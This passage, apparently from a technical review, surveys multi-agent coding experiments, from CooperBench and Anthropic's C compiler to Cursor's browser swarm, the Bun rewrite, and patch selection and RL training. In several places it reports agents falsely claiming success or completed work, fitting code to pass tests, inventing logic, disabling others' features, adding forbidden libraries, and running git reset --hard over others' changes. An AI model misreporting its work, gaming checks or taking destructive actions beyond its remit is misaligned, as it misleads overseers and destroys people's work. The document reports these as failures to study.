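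An equation like this can be useful for choosing between architectures even if it predicts scores poorly. Kim and colleagues report that it picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations held out of the fitting. It did worse with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did better with each. The equation therefore summarizes these experiments reasonably well but is a poor guide to which architecture to use with a new model.

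### Two agents in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make changes that fit together, which none of those six benchmarks does. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two features that can work together but usually require changes to the same code. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the human-written solutions conflict if they are simply merged.

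Two agents each get a description of a different feature and their own copy of the project. They can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's input at its next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. When both have finished, the scaffold uses Git to merge their patches, and a small model fixes conflicts that are only about formatting. The merged code must pass the hidden tests for both features.

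Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to write both features succeeded about twice as often.

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs of agents without messages. Messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models tested, but they didn't significantly change any model's success rate, because the merged programs still failed their tests.

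Git reports a conflict when two patches change the same lines, and agents can avoid conflicts by agreeing on who edits what. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But agreeing on this doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use, so their features didn't work together.

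The same thing could easily happen with the invented `median` function. One agent might make it return `None` for an empty list. Another, working in a different file, might write a report page that expects an error. Git would merge the two patches without a conflict, but the page would break.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, one agent explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

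In a normal repair loop, a test would have exposed the missing check. Here, neither agent could see the other's files or run the merged program before grading, so they got no tool feedback on the combined code. The single agent also had the advantage of reading both feature descriptions. CooperBench therefore shows how badly agents coordinate through messages alone, and a team that merged its work early and ran the tests might do much better.

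Khatua and colleagues tried larger teams on 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline would be unavoidable if each extra agent also brought an extra feature to write, because more features would have to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates are lower, so coordination probably got harder with more agents.

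### Later models

Newer models may coordinate better. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks based on SWE-Bench Pro, in which two sets of changes have to work together. The changes contradict each other in some tasks and complement each other in others. With an orchestrator, the combined patch passed on 58% of the contradictory tasks and 77% of the complementary ones. The oracle reference condition reached 62% and 86%, respectively.

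Those gaps are much smaller than the one in CooperBench, but the orchestrator used 1.58 times as many tokens as the oracle on contradictory tasks and 1.18 times as many on complementary ones. How the agents worked together still mattered. On the contradictory tasks, agents working in parallel with "gold" tests passed only 38%, while the oracle with gold tests passed 98%. The tasks differ from CooperBench's, so we can't attribute the orchestrator's smaller gaps entirely to the newer model.

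*CoCoBench* (2026) found a similar difference between strong and weak models outside programming, on physical tasks that agents plan together. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as the teams grew, while one small model dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%.

### How teams fail

The best-known catalog of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it, Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 run records from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on programming, math and general tasks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

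- **System design:** for example, unclear roles, ambiguous specifications or missing constraints.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, conflicting goals, or agents with different ideas of the current state of the work.
- **Verification:** missing or inadequate checks of the result.

They attribute 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the model. The labels seem fairly reliable, since Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for them, where 1 means perfect agreement between annotators. But agreement on what went wrong doesn't show whether a different team structure would have prevented it. A stronger model might have handled the same ambiguous specification, and a single agent might also have failed on it.

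A catalog of failures is also hard to interpret without successful runs to compare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The groups differed in whether the agents recovered. Agents stuck with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

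This suggests better evidence would help more than a different team of agents. In Pitre and colleagues' comparisons, letting agents search for documents cut the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. The successful debates in the comparison didn't include programming, where a test can provide the evidence. Better instructions may not be enough either, since Khatua and colleagues found only marginal gains from improving the prompts in CooperBench.

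### AgentForge's 40%

Some teams of agents have beaten single agents by a wide margin. AgentForge, by Kumar and colleagues, has five agents, all running on GPT-4o. A planner divides up the task, a coder writes the patch and a tester writes tests for it. If a test fails, a debugger revises the code. Finally, a critic accepts or rejects the result. AgentForge solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14.0% for a single call to GPT-4o.

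That comparison can't show that the team of agents was responsible. The single call had no tools or test results, and it cost $0.054 per task, compared with about $0.14 for AgentForge. A second baseline, a single agent with tools and up to ten steps, solved 12.0% of tasks. The third was SWE-agent's published score of 18.1%, which used a different model. None of these baselines had AgentForge's store of solved tasks or its index of the repository.

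Ao and colleagues, whose argument Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarize, showed that if two systems differ in both their organization and the information they have, a difference in their scores can't be credited to the organization.

Kumar and colleagues also removed one agent at a time, on 100 of the tasks:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| All five agents | 42% |
| No critic | 38% |
| No debugger | 31% |
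| No tester | 28% |
| No planner | 19% |
| Single call | 14% |

Each agent did something useful, but removing an agent also removed a step of the work. Without the tester, for example, the debugger had no test failures to respond to. A single agent could also plan, write tests and debug, and Kumar and colleagues didn't try one with the same instructions and information.

The baselines look odd as well. A single model call with only the bug report solved more tasks than an agent that could read files and run tests. In SWE-agent's experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, a single call with retrieved files solved 2.67% of the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues also list a "patch rate" that is lower than the resolve rate for every system. If patch rate means the share of tasks with a usable patch, this is impossible, because a task can't be solved without one. Until someone repeats the test with a stronger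 single agent, the 40.0% is better evidence for the value of planning and running code than for the value of teams.

### One agent with all the roles

A fairer baseline gives one agent the instructions of the whole team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) did this with three small teams running on GPT-4o mini. For math problems, one agent in the team broke the problem down, another solved it and a third checked the answer. The single agent did all three steps in one reply. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with the team's 94%, and it used 56% fewer tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, the single agent scored 88% and the team 84%, again with less than half the tokens.

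The programming result is less useful because Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax, not whether it worked. Both systems scored 100% on HumanEval by that measure.

Li also describes when one agent can replace a team. The team's agents must run on the same model, work in an order that one agent could follow, and share one history with no private information. A simple sequence of roles meets these conditions. Merging the agents would defeat the purpose of some other teams, such as those that need several independent attempts at a problem or different models.

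Longer inputs may hurt a single agent that takes on many roles, but they aren't the only thing that makes large teams worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents in a discussion and added filler text to keep the total input length constant. On algebra questions, accuracy rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. They attribute the decline to coordination rather than input length. The evidence is thin because there were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four fewer correct answers.

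Teams may also be necessary when no single agent is allowed to see all the information. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) gives each agent its own evidence, permissions and constraints, hidden from the others, and requires the team to produce a patch that passes SWE-bench's tests.

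## Many agents working on one large program

Some programs are so large that an agent's history fills up long before the work is finished. The teams that built such programs in 2026 kept the state of the work in a shared Git repository with notes and tests, and when an agent stopped, they started a new one with an empty history. The shared repository also removed the main handicap of CooperBench's pairs, because each agent could pull in the others' changes and run the combined program.

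### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The goal was a compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

Each agent ran in an endless loop, controlled by a shell script a few lines long. The script started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, which told the agent to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the result was perfect. When a session ended, the script started another. One round went like this:

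1. The session starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and the agent copies the shared repository into it.
2. The agent reads the notes that earlier sessions left and picks a task. It claims the task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to pick something else.
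3. The agent writes and tests code in its own copy.
4. It pulls the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, pushes the result and deletes its claim.

No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message one another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them. Most agents chose whatever problem seemed the most obvious one to work on next, though Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

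Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. To suit a model, the test program printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a search would find both. Agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, so a `--fast` option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples. If the samples were independent, 16 agents would together cover about 81% of the tests at the 10% setting (1 − 0.9¹⁶) and about 15% at the 1% setting.

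Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added automatic checks that kept agents from pushing code that broke existing functions.

### The kernel and the second compiler

Dividing the work depended on having many separate failures. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile.

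The agents couldn't divide the kernel this way, because it is one huge program that either works or doesn't. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately, and overwrote one another's fixes, so 15 of them were in effect redundant.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in those randomly chosen files. If it failed, the agent recompiled some of them with GCC and tested again.

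Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If each agent gives the new compiler a random 50 files, about 64% of the selections contain at least one bad file. An agent whose kernel fails can return half of its 50 files to GCC and rebuild. If the kernel still fails, the agent kept a bad file. If it now works, the bad file is among those the agent returned. About six rebuilds narrow 50 files down to one. Because the selections differ, the agents mostly find different bugs and can fix them at the same time.

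This search misses faults that appear only when the new compiler compiles two particular files, since each file works when GCC compiles the other. Carlini also needed delta debugging, which tests many subsets of the files to find a small one that still fails.

### What the $20,000 bought

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The average session cost about $10 and read a million tokens. The result was 100,000 lines of Rust that could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled programs such as FFmpeg and Postgres, ran the game Doom, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

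Carlini is frank about its limits:

- PCs start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 KB of code for that stage. The new compiler's version was over 60 KB, so on PCs it hands this part to GCC.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that can run, were still buggy. The demonstration used GCC's.
- Even with every optimization on, the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off.
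- It can't build every project, and the Rust code is well below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. The result depended on the model as well as the setup. Opus 4.5, the previous version, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

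Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, the other widely used family of compiler tools, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which followed standard practice. Lattner found nothing new in it and thought that some design choices were meant to pass the tests rather than handle C in general. The compiler would therefore probably do worse on code unlike its tests, and reports in its bug tracker seemed to confirm this.

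Lattner's review also qualifies the phrase "from scratch". The agents had no internet access, but Lattner is sure that the model had trained on the code of GCC and LLVM, and he considers much of the compiler a translation of that code into Rust. So the project is good evidence that agents can build a large program of a well-known kind, but weaker evidence that they can build a kind nobody has written before.

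### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, chose building a web browser as its test. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, started with a single agent running Opus 4.5. It wrote small pieces of code well but lost track of the overall program and repeatedly reported success.

Lin then tried a team of equals, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). The agents coordinated through one shared file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could take the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because the rest were waiting.

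Lin next removed the locks and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the whole browser, so the agents chose small, safe changes and left the hard parts undone.

The next design gave agents different roles. A planner set out the work, an executor managed it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether another was needed. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change partway through. Lin tried merging the planner into the executor and dropping the judge. The executor then had too many jobs. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early.

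Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the last design in more detail. A root planner owns the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, in its own copy of the repository, and has no information about the rest of the system. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report on what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns, so the planner learns about problems without reading all the code. This design has no judge, although the January post still describes one.

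Two attempts at quality control slowed the project down. An integrator agent that checked and merged all the work became a bottleneck, with hundreds of workers waiting for it, so Lin removed it and let the workers resolve their own conflicts. Requiring every commit to be free of errors was also too slow, because dozens of agents could end up trying to fix the same small mistake. Lin allowed errors as long as their number stayed roughly constant, and suggests a separate cleanup before any release.

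When hundreds of agents compiled the same large project on one machine, the disk became the bottleneck. A later run split the code into many independent packages, which greatly reduced compile time and raised throughput severalfold.

### What outsiders found in the browser

The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by Willison (2026), reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, some 300 to a machine. Lin gives a top speed of about 1,000 commits an hour. But the whole project had nearly 30,000 commits, so the average was below 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week. None of these figures measures how much the agents achieved.

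Early visitors to the repository found that its automatic checks were failing and that it lacked instructions for building the browser. Cursor soon added instructions, and *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that following them produced a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once.

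JavaScript, which most modern websites need, didn't work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. The agents also used more existing code than they should have for a browser built "from scratch". They used the Taffy library for two common kinds of page layout, and one agent added the QuickJS JavaScript engine so that it wouldn't have to wait for the one other agents were writing. Lin blames the instructions, which hadn't listed what the agents must write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem.

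Cursor never meant people to use the browser. One of its engineers told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that it wasn't ready to replace Chrome yet. The project was a partial success as a test of coordination, because thousands of agents produced a program that ran and showed real pages. But Cursor didn't compare them with a smaller team on the same budget, so we can't tell how many of the agents were needed.

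### How the two teams shared a repository

| | C compiler | Browser, final design |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns work | Each agent picks and claims a task | Planners write tasks for workers |
| Who settles merge conflicts | The agent that is pushing | The worker that is pushing |
| Errors in shared code | Strict checks, added late | Allowed if they don't build up |
| What counts as done | Test suites pass and real programs compile | Planners judge from code and reports |

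Carlini's agents were organized much like the ones that failed at Cursor, as equals that claimed tasks. One likely reason his setup worked is that each claim was a separate file, so an agent that failed to delete its claim blocked only one task. At Cursor, an agent that kept the lock blocked everyone. The compiler's tests also supplied a long list of separate, clearly defined problems, so Carlini's agents needed a planner less. When they reached the kernel and the list ran out, they got in one another's way too. The two projects also used different models, and neither company tried the other's design.

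Planners may also reduce conflicts. Carlini's agents often ran into them, but Lin says most of the browser's commits had none, because the planners assigned work that rarely overlapped.

The last row of the table matters most for the quality of the result. The agents had copies of the public browser specifications, and in the early stages they also compared screenshots with reference images. But much of a specification is text that an agent has to interpret, and a page can look right and still behave wrongly. This makes a browser harder to check than a compiler, since a compiled program either gives the right output or doesn't.

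### An existing program as the evaluator

GCC helped the compiler team because it was already correct. Any trusted program can be used to check a new program that should do the same thing. The scaffold gives both the same input and compares their outputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand. For example, it could check a rewritten `median` by running the old and new versions on thousands of random lists.

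The method checks only the inputs somebody tries, and it treats the old program's bugs as correct. If the old `median` returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the new one must return 3 too.

Anthropic's guide to moving code between languages describes how Mike Krieger had agents translate an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The tool had no tests that would work in both languages, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and listed every difference. Each failing scenario got its own agent, and the work continued until all seven matched. Seven scenarios leave a lot unchecked, and tests that ran over the next four nights found smaller faults. The guide also recommends testing that the evaluator passes the original program and fails a deliberately broken copy.

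Video games allow an even stricter check. A finished game is machine code, and decompiling it means reconstructing source code that people can read and change. In "matching" decompilation, the original compiler must turn the new source code into exactly the same bytes as the original game. A function that matches will do the same thing for every input, including those nobody tested.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, credits this check with a wave of rebuilt games, including *GoldenEye 007* and *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. With it, an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading its work. But volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games, and agents mostly finished the part where such projects used to stall. Better tools for taking programs apart also helped.

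Progress was fast in 2026. In February, Chris Lewis was stuck with about 75% of *Snowboard Kids 2* matched and thought progress might end there (*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, 2026). By August, Lewis had matched every function of the first *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days, compared with 596 for the sequel (*Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, 2026). However, Lewis had learned a lot from the sequel, and human experts stepped in on 4.8% of the commits that produced a match. In October, Koebler reported that a video game reverse engineering community was closing because AI had made the hobby too easy (*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026).

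*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Maurice Heumann, 2026) describes a project that lacked this check. Three agents decompiled a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their commits. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple variables with far slower lookups. The reviewer accepted these changes partly because it relied on the other agents' comments justifying them instead of checking the original.

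Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. The Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions now match byte for byte.

New products usually have no original to match. OpenAI built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI used several layers of tests and had people review changes in batches, but its engineer still described poor-quality code as one of the problems.

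### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

The best-documented case from later in the year is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

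Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million assertions, were in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could check the Rust version without changes. Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, tried it on three files and then started on all 1,448.

The run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one working folder, and one ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including the other agents'. Another brought changes back with `git stash pop`, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which deletes them. A separate copy of the folder for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and used four copies with 16 agents in each.

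Agents weren't allowed to compile anything at this stage either, because compiling takes minutes. They translated everything first, at up to 1,300 lines a minute, and none of it worked yet. A script then compiled the whole project once, and agents divided up the list of errors. During the final tests, a single process did every rebuild, each covering many fixes. This avoided the problem that Cursor had with hundreds of agents compiling at once.

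Two other agents reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and their prompt told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a fault in code that compiled without errors. The code called a library function that would close a connection later, but Rust would free the connection's memory immediately, so the library would use freed memory. This arrangement makes reviewers less likely to be too trusting, as Heumann's was, though comments in the code could still mislead them.

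Anthropic puts the cost at about $165,000 at its public prices, or roughly 16 cents per line of new code, compared with 20 cents for the C compiler. This estimate leaves out Sumner's own time, most of which went into watching the agents and changing their instructions when they kept making the same mistake. Sumner estimates that a small team of people would have needed a full year.

All of Bun's tests passed before the new version replaced the old one. Claude Code users have been running the new version since June, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Willison, 2026) quotes Sumner as saying "barely anyone noticed". In one benchmark of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Anthropic also counts 19 regressions that appeared after the switch, all since fixed.

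Outside assessments are less complete. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz counted 1,009,257 lines of Rust and 6,755 commits in ten days in the public commit history, which supports Sumner's account of the size and speed. In May, Jiacai Liu (2026) objected that Claude had both written and reviewed the code and that no person had read all of it. Liu also argued that passing tests show little about error handling or concurrency. The 19 faults found later partly support Liu's view, since the tests had missed all of them.

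About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler doesn't fully check how the program uses memory. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argued that the $165,000 had therefore paid for only part of a rewrite, and that turning the literal translation into normal Rust would cost more. Sumner chose a literal translation to keep Bun's behavior the same, and planned to clean up the code gradually after the release of version 1.4.

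## Choosing among attempts and training on test results

An agent can use test results to revise its current program. If it makes several complete attempts at a task, the results can also help it choose which one to submit. Developers can then train the model on the results to improve its later attempts.

### Four ways to choose a patch

Majority voting submits the most common answer. It suits math problems, where correct solutions end in the same number, but two correct patches can look different. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) tried it on SWE-bench Verified with 20 patches per task from Llama 3.3 70B, which was given the right files to edit. Voting raised the share of tasks solved from 5.4% to 16.6%. But most of the model's patches weren't in the required format, and the voting procedure discarded those first. The share of tasks with a usable patch rose from 12.2% to 44.6%,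 while the share of those patches that were correct fell from 44% to 37%. So the gain seems to come from having 20 chances to get the format right, not from agreement between patches.

A second option is to have the model write tests that reproduce the reported bug, run every patch against them and rank the patches by the results. Wei and colleagues did this with the same Llama model after training it on bug repair. It solved 33.6% of the tasks when choosing among 20 patches, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500. Writing more tests also helped, but only up to about 20 per task.

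A trained verifier is a model that estimates whether an attempt succeeded. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built one from SWE-Gym, their set of 2,438 tasks in the style of SWE-bench, taken from 11 other Python projects. They ran agents on these tasks, used the hidden tests to label each run, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. The verifier reads the bug report, the record of the run and the patch, then answers yes or no. Its score is

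r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score r is 0.75. The scaffold submits the patch with the highest score. The verifier doesn't run code, but its input includes the output of whatever the agent ran. It worked best when its training data included both runs by the agent it would later score and runs by stronger models.

The last method, tree search, doesn't wait for complete attempts. In *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024), the agent can return to an earlier point in its work and try something else from there. A second model scores each step and explains the score. The scaffold then continues from the step with the highest value of

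V(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + depth terms

V is the score for taking action a in state s, and N counts how often the search has visited that state or tried that action. The square-root term is larger for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight. The depth terms favor branching early and discourage very long branches.

In one run on the math library SymPy, the agent edited the code, saw its tests pass and stopped. The scoring model pointed out cases the tests might have missed and gave a low score. The agent went back and wrote new tests, which failed, and its next edits fixed the bug. When a search ends with several finished patches, models debate up to five of them, and a judge picks one.

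### The gap between the chosen patch and the best one

The table compares the share of tasks where each method chose a correct patch with the best available result, which is the share where at least one candidate was correct. The verifier results are for SWE-bench Verified and the search results for SWE-bench Lite.

| Method | Agent's model | Single attempt | Chosen patch | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
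| Verifier, 8 runs | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, fine-tuned | 20.6% | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| Verifier, 16 runs | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, fine-tuned | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| Tree search | GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| Tree search | GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| Tree search | Qwen 2.5 72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 25.7% |

Choosing at random would solve about as many tasks as a single attempt, so choosing with the verifier achieved roughly half of the possible gain. Voting and generated tests are harder to judge, because the main results in *SWE-RL* don't show how many tasks would be solved by always choosing the best available patch.

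Tree search left smaller gaps. When at least one finished patch was correct, the step scores alone picked a correct one 73% of the time, and the debate raised this to 84%. But the small gap for Qwen 2.5 72B, where a perfect choice would have added only one point, also means that there was little to choose from. Antoniades and colleagues also compare a search of up to 100 steps across its branches with a single ordinary run. Several independent runs with the same total number of steps might have done as well.

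Combining tests and verifiers can help, since they make different mistakes. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used both and reached 51% on Verified. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 26 attempts per task and lists the same agent at 34.4% with one attempt.

All of these agents are far weaker than current ones. The best models now solve about 97% of Verified in a single attempt, so even choosing perfectly among several attempts could add little. Choosing well could matter much more on benchmarks that these models still often fail.

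### Copying successful runs

Tests can also select training data. A strong model attempts many tasks, the tests filter out the failed runs, and a weaker model learns to predict the actions in the successful ones. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B this way on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising its score on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The trained model is the agent in the verifier rows above.

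Getting the SWE-Gym projects' tests to run took about 200 hours of human work. SWE-smith makes tasks more cheaply by breaking projects that already work. A model rewrites a function badly or undoes an old pull request, or a script changes an operator or removes a loop. If an existing test now fails, the broken project becomes a task, and a model writes the bug report. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360. After training on 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 40.2% of Verified in SWE-agent, up from 6.8%. Claude solved 58.2%.

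More than a quarter of the student's runs contained ten or more commands of the same kind in a row, usually for viewing parts of a file, compared with under 4% of runs by its teacher, Claude. The student's repetitive runs failed 89% of the time. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried using the scaffold to interrupt the repetition, but that didn't seem to raise the resolve rate.

Artificial bugs may also be less useful than real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained models in the same way on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith data, and the models trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse even though it has many more tasks. Training on a much larger collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 22.0% to 64.0% on Verified.

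Training an agent to copy successful runs requires runs from a capable agent. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their agent's own successful runs to the training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, and it uses failed runs as well as successful ones. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe an open-source system that works like this:

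1. The system starts several isolated containers, each with the same repository and bug report.
2. The agent works in each container with its usual scaffold. The system records every token the model generates, because the scaffold may later shorten or rewrite the history.
3. When a run ends, the hidden tests give it a reward of 1 if the task is solved and 0 if it isn't. Runs that crashed for technical reasons don't count.
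4. The system compares each reward with the average for the same task.
5. An update to the weights makes the model's actions in better-than-average runs more likely and those in worse runs less likely.

The comparison in step 4 is the group-relative advantage. If G runs of one task get rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of run i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose one of four runs passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The successful run gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the variance gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

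With the histories h and actions a from the agent loop, the basic policy-gradient objective is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i Σ_t A_i log π_θ(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t}) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and E is the average over tasks. Training changes θ to increase J, treating the advantages as fixed. The model reads tool output as part of the history but doesn't learn to produce it.

One batch of runs could push the weights too far, so practical versions limit each update. They replace the logarithm with the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its probability when the run took place:

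min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A )

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε₂ = 0.28, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a successful action's probability once it has risen by 28%. Du and colleagues use a variant called GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole run, adjusted for the run's length.

If all the runs of a task fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each of the G runs in a group succeeds with probability q, this happens to a share q^G + (1 − q)^G of groups. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that with eight runs per task, this leaves no training signal in 43% of groups at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05, so the model learns least often from the hard tasks it most needs to learn.

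### What to reward

Mehta and colleagues get around this by giving partial credit. A run that passes 3 of 12 tests for the requested change earns 0.25, so one failed run can rank above another. But a run that breaks even one existing test earns zero, so the agent can't earn reward by adding new features at the expense of old ones.

They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with downloadable weights, on 1,700 tasks written by experts at Surge AI, where the researchers work. After one pass through the tasks, it improved on all six benchmarks they tried:

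| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (whole systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each trained score comes from a single run, and the gain on SWE-Marathon is four more tasks out of 20. Together, though, the gains are too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

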